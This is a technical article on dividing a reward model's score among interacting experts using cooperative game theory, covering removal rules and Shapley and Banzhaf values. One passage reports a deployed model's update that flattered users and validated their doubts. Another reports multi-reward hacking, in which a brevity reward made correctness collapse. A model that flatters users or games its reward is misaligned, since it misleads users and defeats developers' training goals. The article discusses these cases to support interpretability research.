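# Attributing reward to interacting model components when contributions are not additive

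## Reward models built from several experts

A reward model gives a scalar score, a single number, to a response to a prompt. Developers train it on human or AI preferences and then use it so that people don't have to read every response. They mainly use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers can also use the scores to pick the best of several responses.

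Many reward models combine scores from several experts into one reward. One expert may score helpfulness, another safety, and another code quality. Attribution divides the reward, or the difference between two rewards, among the experts. This is simple when the scores are added together, but otherwise the credit an expert deserves depends on which other experts are present. Researchers have borrowed tools for this case from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how a group should share what its members produce together.

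### Preference pairs and the margin

The usual training data are preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt x, a response y_w that an annotator chose, and a response y_l that the annotator rejected. The annotator never writes down a score, so the training method needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item i a positive strength p_i and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as p_i = e^(r_i), where r_i can be any number, turns this into

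P(y_w preferred to y_l, given x) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difference inside the brackets, the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one, is called the margin. A margin of 0 means a 50% chance that the annotator prefers the chosen response, a margin of 1 means 73%, and a margin of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average of −log σ(margin). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction, in which developers attach a small linear layer, called a head, to a language model. The head turns the model's internal state at the last token into one number.

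Predicted preferences depend only on the differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions, so a reward of 7.2 is meaningful only in comparison with another reward.

### Why the source of a score matters

Nobody can tell from a single score why it is high. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 40% of a response's high score comes from its helpfulness and 60% from its length. A developer who saw this breakdown would suspect the reward model of favouring long answers, and could try to shift the weight back to helpfulness. Without it, the developer would go on training a language model to write needlessly long answers.

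In April 2025, OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company began rolling it back three days later. Among other changes, the update had introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI gave an early assessment that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It gave no figures. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) found that adding a reward for brevity to a reward for correctness can make correctness collapse, and they call the failure "a property of the aggregate, not of any individual channel". If they are right, testing each reward separately will not reveal such failures.

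### The gated form

One reason to build a reward model from several experts is that a response can be better in one respect and worse in another. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) notes that human annotators agree on only about 60 to 75% of comparisons, partly for this reason. The paper introduced mixture-of-experts to reward modelling, using several specialised scorers and a mechanism that decides how much each one counts. DMoERM first sends a prompt to one of five task-specific models, and a small neural network inside that model then merges the outputs of several capability experts. Because this network is non-linear, no expert has a term of its own in the final score.

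Later designs mostly use a weighted average, which does give each expert its own term. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, write it as

r(x, y) = Σ π_k(x) r_k(x, y), summed over k = 1, …, K.

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and K is the number of experts. Each expert is a scoring module, and expert k gives the response the score r_k(x, y). The router, also called the gate, assigns that expert the weight π_k(x). The weights are never negative and sum to one. A reward model with this structure is called a gated reward model. In their implementation, each expert is only a linear head on a shared language model, and the router is a neural network with one hidden layer.

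The router's input is the prompt and not the response, so both responses in a pair get the same weights. The margin therefore splits into one term per expert:

margin = Σ π_k(x) [r_k(x, y_w) − r_k(x, y_l)].

Each term is a contribution contrast, the router weight times the difference between the expert's two scores. Suppose two experts have weights 0.7 and 0.3. The first scores the chosen response 2 and the rejected one 1, while the second scores them 1 and 2. Their contribution contrasts are +0.7 and −0.3, which sum to a margin of 0.4, so the model predicts a 60% chance that the annotator prefers the chosen response. The weights alone don't show that the second expert favors the rejected response. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to interpreting experts by their weights in *Beyond Routing Weights*, since the weights show which prompts an expert receives but not how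 it judges the responses.

### ArmoRM: experts with names

Wang, Xiong and their co-authors made this form well known with ArmoRM, released in 2024. Its experts are 19 objectives, including helpfulness, truthfulness, safety, verbosity and code readability, on which human or AI annotators had already rated responses in eight datasets. The team trained a linear layer to predict the ratings directly. They didn't use pairs at this stage because converting ratings to pairs loses information. For example, two responses rated 1 and 5 yield the same label as two rated 2 and 3. They then froze this layer and trained the gate on ordinary preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. On RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, ArmoRM scored 89.0 in 2024, against 83.6 for the single-score model that supplied its backbone.

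Some of the 19 objectives are very similar. For example, two datasets each have a "helpfulness" rating, one from human annotators and one from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues kept the two ratings separate because the judges and rubrics differed. Anyone who divides credit among these experts has to decide how to treat near-duplicates.

The gate had a further problem. Most of the objectives correlated strongly with verbosity, so any average with non-negative weights would have favoured long answers. ArmoRM therefore subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each objective before averaging:

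r′_i = r_i − λ_i r_verbose.

The team chose each λ_i so that the corrected objective has zero rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. At first sight this ties every expert to every other through verbosity. But write g_i(x) for the gate's weight on objective i and collect the terms:

R = Σ g_i(x) (r_i − λ_i r_verbose) = Σ g_i(x) r_i − (Σ λ_i g_i(x)) r_verbose.

For a fixed prompt, the total is still a linear combination of the 19 original scores. Every objective other than verbosity keeps its gate weight as its coefficient, and verbosity's coefficient is its own gate weight minus the sum of all the λ_i g_i(x). That coefficient can be negative, so the total is no longer a weighted average of the original scores. The demonstration code in RLHFlow's *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)*, the page that accompanies the released model, checks numerically that this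 linear combination equals the total. Its example prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful". The largest coefficients by magnitude are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for instruction-following. It is odd for code complexity to have the most weight in a vocabulary question, which suggests some caution about inferring what an expert does from its label.

Even when the reward is linear, credit can be assigned in more than one way. The penalty can be assigned entirely to verbosity, as in the collected formula, or each objective can be assigned its own share. The total is the same either way, but the individual credits differ.

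### MiCRo: experts without names

Ratings on 19 objectives are expensive, and they fix in advance what the experts can be about. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, instead learn the experts from plain chosen-and-rejected pairs. They assume that the annotators fall into K hidden groups, each with its own reward function, and model the preference probability as

P(y_w preferred to y_l, given x) = Σ π_k(x) σ(r_k(x, y_w) − r_k(x, y_l)).

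The MiCRo paper proves that if preferences come from a mixture of groups, a single Bradley-Terry model has an error that extra capacity cannot remove, and that this error rises with the disagreement between the groups. After training its experts, MiCRo adapts the router to a user's stated context with a small number of labelled examples, giving more weight to the experts that predicted those examples well. The experts come without descriptions, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one responds to, and they may not differ much.

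MiCRo's formula averages probabilities, whereas the gated form averages scores, so the two can rank the same pair of responses differently. If the weights are again 0.7 and 0.3 and the experts' score differences are +1 and −4, averaging the scores gives a margin of −0.5 and a 38% chance for the chosen response. Averaging the probabilities gives 52%, because an expert's probability cannot fall below zero, however negative its score difference. The models in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* use the average of probabilities in training and the average of scores for the final reward. Anyone attributing reward to the experts therefore has to state which output they are dividing. The experts' terms add up exactly to the margin when scores are averaged, and to the probability when probabilities are averaged.

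### A reward model as a cooperative game

Terms from game theory make such statements precise. A component is any part that receives credit, whether an expert, a scoring criterion, or a piece of a neural network such as a layer. A coalition is a subset of components left in place while the others are removed. The value function v(S) is the output measured when only the components in coalition S are in place. (In reinforcement learning, "value function" means expected future reward instead.) The components and v together form a cooperative game.

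In the example with contribution contrasts of +0.7 and −0.3, let the output be the margin and removal mean setting an expert's term to zero. Then v is 0 for the empty coalition, 0.7 for the first expert alone, −0.3 for the second alone and 0.4 for both. This is an additive game, meaning that v(S) is the sum of a fixed amount for each member of S. Removing a component from an additive game changes the output by the same amount whatever else is present, which leaves little room to dispute how much each component contributes.

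Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) point out in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* that when a component is zeroed, the rest of the network keeps running on internal signals unlike those it normally produces. A removal rule specifies what replaces the missing component, such as zero, an average, or a redistribution of its weight. That choice can determine whether a gated reward model counts as additive.

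Games stop being additive when components interact. Synergy is a joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects, as when neither of two experts can overturn a preference alone but the pair can. Redundancy is a joint effect smaller than that sum, as when two experts detect the same flaw and either one would have been enough to sink the response. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, measure both with one expression. For components i and j joining a coalition T, it is

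v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T).

A positive result means synergy in the presence of T, and a negative one means redundancy. The same two components may help each other for one choice of T and duplicate each other for another.

### Faithful and stable

Every attribution discussed from here on faces two tests. The first is faithfulness, which is how well the attribution predicts the output for coalitions that were not used to fit it. For credits assigned to single components, Tsai and colleagues want the credits of a coalition's members to add up to roughly v of that coalition. Shah and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with between 2,306 and 82,944 components. They switched off random subsets, fitted one additive score per component to the results, and compared predictions with measurements on fresh subsets. The additive scores predicted well, even though the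 components of such networks interact heavily, and they beat scores obtained by switching off one component at a time. However, the study measured accuracy by correlation, which ignores scale, so credits that were all twice as large as they should be would still pass.

An attribution is stable if it changes little under noise, retraining, or an equivalent rewriting of the model. Stability is a separate requirement from faithfulness. A rule that always splits credit equally is perfectly stable but usually predicts poorly, while a faithful attribution of one trained model may change considerably when the model is retrained.

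A Bradley-Terry reward model can be rewritten without changing its predictions. If the first expert has a router weight of 0.7, adding 5 to all its scores raises the total reward of every response by 3.5 but leaves every margin, and so every prediction, the same. If removing an expert again means setting its score to zero, an attribution of a single response's reward would now give the first expert 3.5 more credit, while an attribution of the margin would not change. ArmoRM's objectives partly avoid this problem because annotators' ratings fix their level. MiCRo learns its experts only from differences between two responses, so its loss does not determine where an expert's zero lies.

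## How removing experts defines a cooperative game

A trained reward model gives one output, with all its experts present, but a cooperative game requires an output for every coalition of experts. The analyst has to decide what the model would have done with some experts missing. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing explanation methods all work by removing parts of a model's input and measuring what changes. The methods differ in how they remove a part, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they turn the measurements into credits.

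Computing credit for experts first requires choosing which parts of the model are the players, which output to measure, what replaces a removed expert, and whether to use one preference pair or a whole dataset. Changing any of these choices can make an additive game non-additive, or the reverse.

### Zeroing and rescaling

A constructed example has three experts, A, B and C, and one preference pair. The router gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their own margins on the pair are +2, −1 and −4. The contribution contrasts are then 1.0, −0.3 and −0.8, which add up to −0.1, so the model narrowly ranks the rejected response first.

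Zeroing is a removal rule that sets the missing experts' terms to zero. Rescaling also drops those terms, then raises the remaining weights so they sum to one again. With A and B in place, zeroing gives 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7. Rescaling divides that by the remaining weight of 0.8 to give 0.875.

| Experts in place | Margin, zeroing | Margin, rescaling | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | undefined (set to 0) | tie |
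| A | 1.0 | 2 | chosen |
| B | −0.3 | −1 | rejected |
| C | −0.8 | −4 | rejected |
| A, B | 0.7 | 0.875 | chosen |
| A, C | 0.2 | 0.286 | chosen |
| B, C | −1.1 | −2.2 | rejected |
| A, B, C | −0.1 | −0.1 | rejected |

The zeroed game is additive, so adding B lowers the margin by 0.3 whichever other experts are present. In the rescaled game, adding B to A lowers the margin by 1.125, and adding B to A and C lowers it by 0.386. Adding B to C raises the margin by 1.8, because B takes weight away from C, whose own margin is even more negative. B can therefore appear to help or hurt the chosen response depending on which other experts are present, although its scores never change.

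Deleting an expert and leaving the rest of the model alone nevertheless rescales the remaining weights, because routers usually compute them with a softmax, which makes the weights sum to one over whichever experts remain. The result can differ greatly from what the full model does. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang and colleagues report the weights that one of their trained models used for a question about electron shells: 0.967 for one expert and 0.025 for the next. Deleting the dominant expert raises the next one's share to about three quarters, so the rescaled margin would depend mostly on an expert that had almost no weight in the full model on that prompt.

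A third rule keeps the missing expert's term but fixes it at its average over a dataset. This game is also additive on a single pair, but the credits change. If C's contrast averages −0.8 across the dataset, C gets no credit or blame on this pair, because its contrast here equals that average.

I don't think any one of these rules is correct. Zeroing measures how much of the margin came from an expert's term, rescaling measures what a smaller model would output, and averaging measures how far the expert's output was from its average.

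### Reading the winner or the probability

Rescaling divides the margin by a positive number, so the two middle columns of the table always have the same sign and the winner never changes. This is guaranteed only when the weights are non-negative. ArmoRM's verbosity coefficient was −0.109 on the synonyms prompt, and rescaling that coefficient alone to one would turn a penalty on length into a reward.

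Now let the output be the winner, with v(S) = 1 if the rejected response wins and 0 otherwise. When A is present, neither B nor C alone can overturn A's preference, but together they do. The interaction expression from Tsai and colleagues then gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for B and C, which is synergy. Without A, either of them is enough, and the expression gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which is redundancy. The decision to prefer the rejected response is thus due to B and C jointly, even though the reward is a plain sum. Similarly, in a weighted vote, two small parties may be able to outvote a large one only by voting together.

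The preference probability falls between these cases. If the output is σ(margin) and removal means zeroing, adding B lowers the probability by 6.0 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on which experts are already present. The effect is close to additive because σ is nearly straight around zero. σ flattens further from zero, so raising the margin from 0 to 1 adds 23 points to the probability, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds about one.

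There is also more than one probability to read. Applying σ to the combined margin gives σ(−0.1) = 0.475, so the rejected response wins. Averaging the experts' probabilities, as Shen and colleagues do in MiCRo, gives a different answer:

0.5 × σ(2) + 0.3 × σ(−1) + 0.2 × σ(−4) = 0.525.

On this reading the chosen response wins, because C's extreme margin counts for much less as a probability. If removing an expert means setting its margin to zero, and so its probability to 0.5, the averaged probability is again an additive game. Its value is 0.5 with every expert removed; A adds 0.190, B subtracts 0.069 and C subtracts 0.096.

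Wang and colleagues train on the averaged probability because it gives each expert its own learning signal for each comparison. But on a pair like this one, that probability is higher for the right response, while their finished reward model, which averages scores, would give the wrong one a higher score. Attributing the training probability would therefore explain a ranking that the finished model doesn't produce.

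### Players and datasets

Merging players can remove an interaction from the game. Suppose the analyst treats B and C as a single player, as one might with near-duplicate experts. In the winner game, A alone is then worth 0, the merged player is worth 1, and the two together are worth 1. The game is now additive, and the merged player, whose worth includes the joint effect of B and C, gets all the credit for the decision.

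Splitting players can create an interaction. If the router is a separate player and removing it gives every expert a weight of one third, then under zeroing, expert A contributes 1.0 with the router in place and 0.67 without it. An interaction like this arises whenever the values of two players are multiplied together, as a gate and a score are.

The fourth choice is whether to use one preference pair or a dataset. Averaging additive games gives another additive game, so the mean margin under zeroing stays additive. Accuracy averages the winner game over many pairs and is usually not additive, but averaging can hide interactions. Suppose D and E are the players and the rest of the model stays fixed. On one preference pair, either expert alone is enough to make the chosen response win, while on another, both are needed. Accuracy over the two pairs is 0% with neither expert, 50% with either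 one and 100% with both. This game is additive even though the experts are redundant on the first pair and synergistic on the second.

Some combinations of removal rule and output produce no information. If the removal rule replaces an expert's contrast with its dataset average, and the output is the mean margin over the same dataset, then every coalition has the same value. Every expert therefore gets zero credit, even if the model's accuracy falls sharply when that expert is removed.

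### What removal does to working models

Language models built from experts are a harder test of removal rules than arithmetic is. Each expert layer can hold a hundred or more small networks, the experts. In top-k routing, a router picks the k experts with the highest weights for each token, and the layer adds their weighted outputs to the signal from the layer below.

In *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026) disabled the same experts under four rules. These were zeroing, rescaling and two kinds of re-routing, in which the next-best experts fill the empty places. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. DeepSeek-V2-Lite had a perplexity of 9.00 before any experts were disabled. With half of them disabled, its perplexity was 17.21 under zeroing and 258,621.64 under rescaling.

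The missing experts were identical in both runs, so the difference comes entirely from the weights of the experts that stayed. During training, the weights of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's selected experts sum to less than one. Rescaling them to one makes the experts' output too large relative to the signal that bypasses them, and the error carries through successive layers. Granite-3.1-3B was trained with selected weights that sum to one, and rescaling (73.98) harmed it less than zeroing (112.63). The worst rule for Granite was re-routing with unnormalised weights, at 10,301.60. Cheng and colleagues correctly predicted the worst rule for each of five models from its training convention.

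*What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in accuracy. When half the experts were removed from four models and tokens were re-routed, accuracy was 1.7 to 4.7 points higher with the scale used in training than with the alternative. With a quarter of the experts removed, the difference was clear only in the two models trained without normalised weights.

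The catastrophic effect probably doesn't carry over to gated reward models, because the weighted average is the last step and no later layer receives a wrongly scaled signal. But scale still matters, because a gated reward model's weights sum to one during training. Rescaling the remaining weights preserves the trained scale, while zeroing alone shrinks it. In the three-expert example, zeroing C leaves a margin of 0.7, whereas a model made of A and B would have 0.875. Zeroing keeps the game additive, but it also produces underconfident coalitions.

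These experiments also show that the measured effect of removing experts depends on the output chosen. With half of OLMoE's experts disabled, re-routing, zeroing and rescaling gave perplexities of about 233, 799 and 16,073, but accuracy on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test, stayed between 24% and 26.4%, roughly the level of guessing. A game with MMLU accuracy as its output would therefore assign all three models nearly the same value. When Ali and colleagues replaced a quarter of the experts with their average outputs, the models kept 92 to 97% of their multiple-choice accuracy but only 5 to 65% of their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

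Squaring the change in output also creates interactions. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, choose which experts to remove by estimating the squared change in a layer's output. In the three-expert example, removing B shifts the margin by 0.3, removing C shifts it by 0.8, and removing both shifts it by 1.1. The squares are 0.09, 0.64 and 1.21, so the square for removing both exceeds the sum of the other two by a pair term of 0.48. In the language model GLM-4.5-Air, pair terms averaged 33% the size of the single-expert terms. The pair term is zero for two experts that the router never selects together.

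The HOPE method uses only the sizes of the experts' outputs and ignores their directions. In the example, removing A and B changes the margin by 0.7 because their effects partly cancel, so the squared change is 0.49. Adding their sizes would give 1.3 and a squared change of 1.69. Even so, the pair terms seem useful. On agentic coding tasks with heavy pruning, HOPE beat REAP, a nearly identical method without pair terms, in every experiment, by 2.8 points on average.

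### Scores that pass through another network

In all the gated examples so far, the analyst could at least choose an output and a removal rule that made the game additive. DMoERM, the design by Quan, does not offer this option. Its merging network receives an embedding, a list of numbers, from each capability expert, joins these into one long list z and computes

r = σ(W₁ PReLU(W₀ z + B₀) + B₁).

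W₀, W₁, B₀ and B₁ are learned weights and biases. PReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a learned factor. Suppose that factor is 0.25, that one of the network's internal units starts at −1, and that each of two experts adds 1 to it. The first expert to join moves the unit's output from −0.25 to 0 and the second moves it from 0 to 1, so whichever expert joins second looks four times as important. An analyst can avoid the curvature of the outer σ by using the value before σ, but the bend in PReLU remains.

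Removal is also harder to define for an embedding than for a contribution contrast, where zero means no preference. Replacing an embedding with zeros just gives the final network another embedding, possibly one unlike any it received in training.

In an intermediate stage of training, DMoERM gives each expert a small head that scores one capability, such as empathy in a roleplay. On roleplay data, these heads matched the capability labels 80 to 86% of the time. Quan suggests using them to find out which aspects of a response are good or bad. But the last stage of training discards the heads and feeds the embeddings straight into the merging network. A low empathy score therefore doesn't measure how much empathy affected the reward, though it may well describe the response correctly.

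Quan merged embeddings rather than scores to capture correlations between capabilities. The full design agreed with human labels 70.7% of the time, compared with 62.6% for the best conventional ensembles of the same model size. Those ensembles combined models that differed only in their random seeds, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the non-linear merging.

### Coalitions that never occur

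DMoERM's outer router sends each prompt to exactly one task-specific model, so no two of these models ever score a response together. Top-k routing also limits which experts can act together. Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, has eight experts in each layer and uses two of them per token, so only the 28 pairs among the 256 possible coalitions in a layer can be active. A cooperative game is supposed to divide the value of the full set, but the eight experts are never all active together.

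One solution is to define a coalition as the set of available experts and let the router choose among them. Every coalition with at least k members then has a value. Suppose the router in the three-expert example used only the available expert with the highest weight, and gave it a weight of one. Any coalition containing A would have a margin of 2, B and C together would have −1, and C alone would have −4. B and C contribute nothing while A is available, and B matters only as a substitute. This redundancy comes from top-k routing, regardless of what the experts have learned.

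The other solution is to count only the sets that the router selects. Game theorists have studied restrictions of this kind since 1977, when Roger Myerson analysed games in which players can cooperate only through the links of a communication network. A coalition that splits into disconnected pieces is worth the sum of the pieces' separate values. Each player's credit is its Shapley value in this restricted game, which averages the player's marginal effect over all orders in which the players could join.

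It would be natural to link any two experts that the router selects together. If B and C had no link in the rescaled example, their coalition would be worth −1 − 4 = −5 instead of −2.2, and the interaction between them would be zero by definition. Myerson's construction only partly fits top-k routing, because it still needs values for single experts and for connected groups larger than k, which the router never selects.

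### Two games on language-model experts

*SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) presents a method for deciding which experts to delete from a language model. The method runs the model on 25 examples of a task and records which set of experts the router selects for each token. It defines the game using only these observed sets. A coalition's value is the number of times the router selected exactly that set, so the game does not measure the quality of the model's answers.

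To find an expert's marginal effect, SHAPE needs the value of the set without that expert, but the router never produces that smaller set. SHAPE substitutes the number of distinct observed sets that contain all the other members, multiplied by a scaling factor. Each expert has its own factor, the largest that keeps all of that expert's marginal effects nonnegative. SHAPE then averages these effects over the sets in which the expert appeared and divides by k.

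This construction can give every expert in a layer a score of zero, even though together they produce all of the layer's output. Suppose a layer has three experts and top-2 routing, and the router picks each of the three pairs 30 times. Removing an expert from a pair leaves one partner, which appears in two observed pairs. The scaling factor is 30 / 2 = 15, the substitute value is 15 × 2 = 30, and the marginal effect is 30 − 30 = 0 for every expert. Zhang states that the method doesn't aim to recover exact Shapley values, and its scores can be far from them.

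Pruning 40% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts with SHAPE lowered its average over seven benchmarks from 82.92 to 81.31. Deleting the least frequently used experts instead lowered it to 57.33, and the best competing method reached 79.05. Some details of the paper don't match. It gives a closed formula for the scores but reports using Monte Carlo sampling in the experiments, and it lists two averages, 79.02 and 77.53, for GPT-OSS-20B at 40% pruning. More importantly, a good pruned model shows that the ranking put useful experts near the top, but it doesn't test whether the credits predict the output of other coalitions.

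*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) treats all 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B, eight in each of 32 layers, as players. The value of a coalition is the model's score on a task when only those experts contribute. The paper uses nine small tasks: addition, subtraction and multiplication of large numbers, recognising each of five languages, and naming capital cities. It describes removal as excluding an expert's contribution, which could mean either zeroing or rescaling.

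256 players can form about 10^77 coalitions, so the team estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orderings. This took just under nine days on one A100 graphics processor, even with the model compressed to 4-bit precision. The tasks were tiny, with 30 problems for each arithmetic operation and 15 sentences for each language.

Removing one expert in the first layer cut average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, whereas removing the other seven experts in that layer made little difference. The team then tested whether credits computed on arithmetic would carry over to GSM8K, where the intact model scored about 65%. Removing the 70 experts with the lowest credits reduced accuracy by 14%. Removing just one high-credit expert reduced it by about as much, and removing the 40 with the highest credits reduced it to zero.

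That is better evidence than SHAPE offers, because the team removed experts and measured the result on a task they had not used to compute the credits. But the team tested only the two ends of the ranking. The credits themselves may also be unreliable, because the model collapsed after 40 removals, and most coalitions in a random ordering lack far more than 40 of the 256 experts. Many of the marginal effects in the average therefore probably come from models that had already stopped working.

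Low credits also did not reliably identify useless experts. Removing the lowest-ranked expert slightly improved the GSM8K score, but removing the five lowest-ranked reduced it by 4% on average. Redundancy is one possible reason, since two experts that can replace each other may each look dispensable until both are removed. Dixit and colleagues note that individual contributions cannot reveal such overlaps, and they left pairwise interactions to future work.

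## Crediting single components: leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values

Once the analyst has fixed the players, the output and the removal rule, each coalition S has a value v(S). An attribution method turns these values into one credit per expert. The three usual methods all start from expert i's marginal effect on a coalition S, v(S with i) − v(S), which is the change in output when i joins. They differ only in how much weight they give to coalitions of different sizes.

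The leave-one-out effect uses one marginal effect and ignores the rest. If N is the full set of n experts, it is

LOO_i = v(N) − v(N without i).

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, averages over orders. Suppose the experts join one at a time in a random order. Expert i's Shapley value is the average change in output at the moment it joins, over all n! possible orders. Collecting the orders in which exactly the members of S come before i gives

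φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)], summed over every S that lacks i.

Expert i is equally likely to join first, last or at any point between, so each coalition size has a total weight of 1/n.

The Banzhaf value comes from John Banzhaf's work on voting power in the 1960s. It gives every coalition of the other experts the same weight:

β_i = (1 / 2^(n−1)) × Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)], summed over the same coalitions.

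This is the average effect of expert i when a coin toss decides whether each of the others is present.

In the rescaled game from the three-expert example, A's marginal effects are 2 on the empty coalition, 1.875 on B, 4.286 on C, and 2.10 on B and C together. The Shapley weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so A's Shapley value is 2.39. The Banzhaf weights are all 1/4, so its Banzhaf value is 2.57. A's leave-one-out effect is its marginal effect on B and C together, 2.10.

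| Method and removal rule | A | B | C | Sum before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three methods, zeroing | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.10 |
| Leave-one-out, rescaling | 2.10 | −0.39 | −0.98 | 0.74 |
| Shapley, rescaling | 2.39 | −0.35 | −2.14 | −0.10 |
| Banzhaf, rescaling | 2.57 | −0.18 | −1.97 | 0.42 |

The zeroed game is additive, so any average of an expert's marginal effects equals its contribution contrast. The methods disagree under rescaling, most of all about C. C alone has a margin of −4, which has a weight of one third in its Shapley value and zero in its leave-one-out effect. B's credits are small under all three methods, but its marginal effects range from −1.125 to +1.8.

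The Shapley and Banzhaf values also depend on the output for the empty coalition, which the example sets to 0. Setting it to −1, the plain average of the three experts' own margins, would add 1/3 to every Shapley value and move B's from −0.35 to −0.02. The leave-one-out effects would not change.

### The axioms

Shapley derived his value from properties, called axioms, that a division of credit should have. The usual modern list has four.

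Linearity means that the credits for a sum of two games are the sums of the credits for each, and that scaling a game scales its credits by the same factor. An expert's credit for the mean margin over a dataset therefore equals the mean of its credits over the preference pairs. Its credit for a margin equals its credit for the chosen response's reward minus its credit for the rejected response's reward. Because σ is nonlinear, applying it to margin credits doesn't produce credits for the preference probability.

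Symmetry means that two experts with the same effect on every coalition get the same credit. It usually doesn't apply to two helpfulness experts with identical scores but different router weights, because their effects differ.

The dummy axiom covers an expert that changes the output by the same amount whichever coalition it joins. Its credit must equal that amount, which is zero if it never changes the output. The condition applies to v, not to the expert's scores. Suppose C scored both responses equally. Under zeroing, it would be a dummy with zero credit. Under rescaling, it would still take weight from A and cut A's margin from 2 to 1.43, so the axiom would not guarantee it zero credit. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) objects that this axiom relies on additive contributions, which are rare in machine learning. That objection seems too strong, because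 a component that matters only in combination changes the output of some coalitions but not others, so the axiom doesn't apply to it.

Efficiency means that the credits add up to v(N), or to v(N) − v(empty) if the empty coalition has a nonzero value. Anyone who says that 60% of a reward comes from length is assuming efficiency.

Shapley proved in 1953 that exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives a short proof using unanimity games. In a unanimity game, the output is 1 if every member of some group R is present, and 0 otherwise. Experts outside R never change the output, so they get zero credit by the dummy axiom. The members of R are interchangeable, so they get equal credit by symmetry, and each gets 1/|R| by efficiency. Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, so linearity determines the credits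 in every game.

The proof uses every axiom. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) note in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that keeping efficiency but dropping any of the other three axioms allows other divisions. For example, giving every expert v(N)/n is linear, symmetric and efficient, but it rewards experts that do nothing.

### What the Banzhaf value gives up

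Leave-one-out effects and Banzhaf values satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, but not efficiency. Rules that satisfy the first three are called semivalues. Wang and Jia (2022) explain in *Data Banzhaf* that every semivalue is a weighted average of marginal effects whose weights depend only on coalition size. They study the value of training data, so the players are data points and the output is the accuracy of a model trained on them. They favour the Banzhaf value because its rankings withstand more noise in v, and they consider efficiency unnecessary when only the ranking matters.

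In a reward breakdown, the amounts matter too. In the rescaled game the Banzhaf values sum to 0.42, although the margin is −0.10. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) recommends the common remedy of normalising, which multiplies all the values by one factor so that they sum to the margin. Here that factor is −0.24, which reverses every sign. A, the only expert that favours the chosen response, would get −0.62, and C would get +0.48. Normalising is safe only when the raw sum has the same sign as the margin and isn't close to zero. A reward model's margin can easily be close to zero on the pairs that most need explaining.

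In exchange, the Banzhaf value satisfies 2-efficiency, which Tsai and colleagues use in place of efficiency. If an analyst merges two players, the merged player's value equals the sum of their separate values. In the winner game, where v is 1 if the rejected response wins, B and C have Banzhaf values of 1/2 each, and the merged player has a value of 1. Their Shapley values are 2/3 each, but the merged player again gets 1, so merging reduces their combined credit from 4/3 to 1. This difference matters for reward models with near-duplicate experts.

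### Both values as additive fits

The Shapley and Banzhaf values can also be derived without any axioms about fairness. Suppose the analyst wants to predict every coalition's output from a constant c plus one credit e_i for each member present. The best credits minimise

Σ μ(S) [v(S) − c − Σ e_i]²,

where the outer sum runs over all coalitions, the inner sum over the members of S, and μ(S) is the importance of getting S right. Tsai and colleagues recall two older results about this problem. If all coalitions have equal weight, the best credits are the Banzhaf values. The Shapley values result if the fit must be exact for the empty and full coalitions and every other coalition has a weight proportional to

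(n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. Each value is therefore the most faithful additive summary for one choice of which coalitions matter.

With three experts, the formula gives all six intermediate coalitions the same weight, so the two fits differ only in that the Shapley fit must match the empty coalition and the full model exactly. In the rescaled game, the root-mean-square error over all eight coalitions is 0.67 for the Banzhaf fit and 0.83 for the Shapley fit. The Banzhaf fit has the lower average error, but it predicts a margin of −0.31 for the full model instead of −0.10. Neither fit does well on C alone, whose margin is −4. The Banzhaf fit predicts −2.70 and the Shapley fit −2.14.

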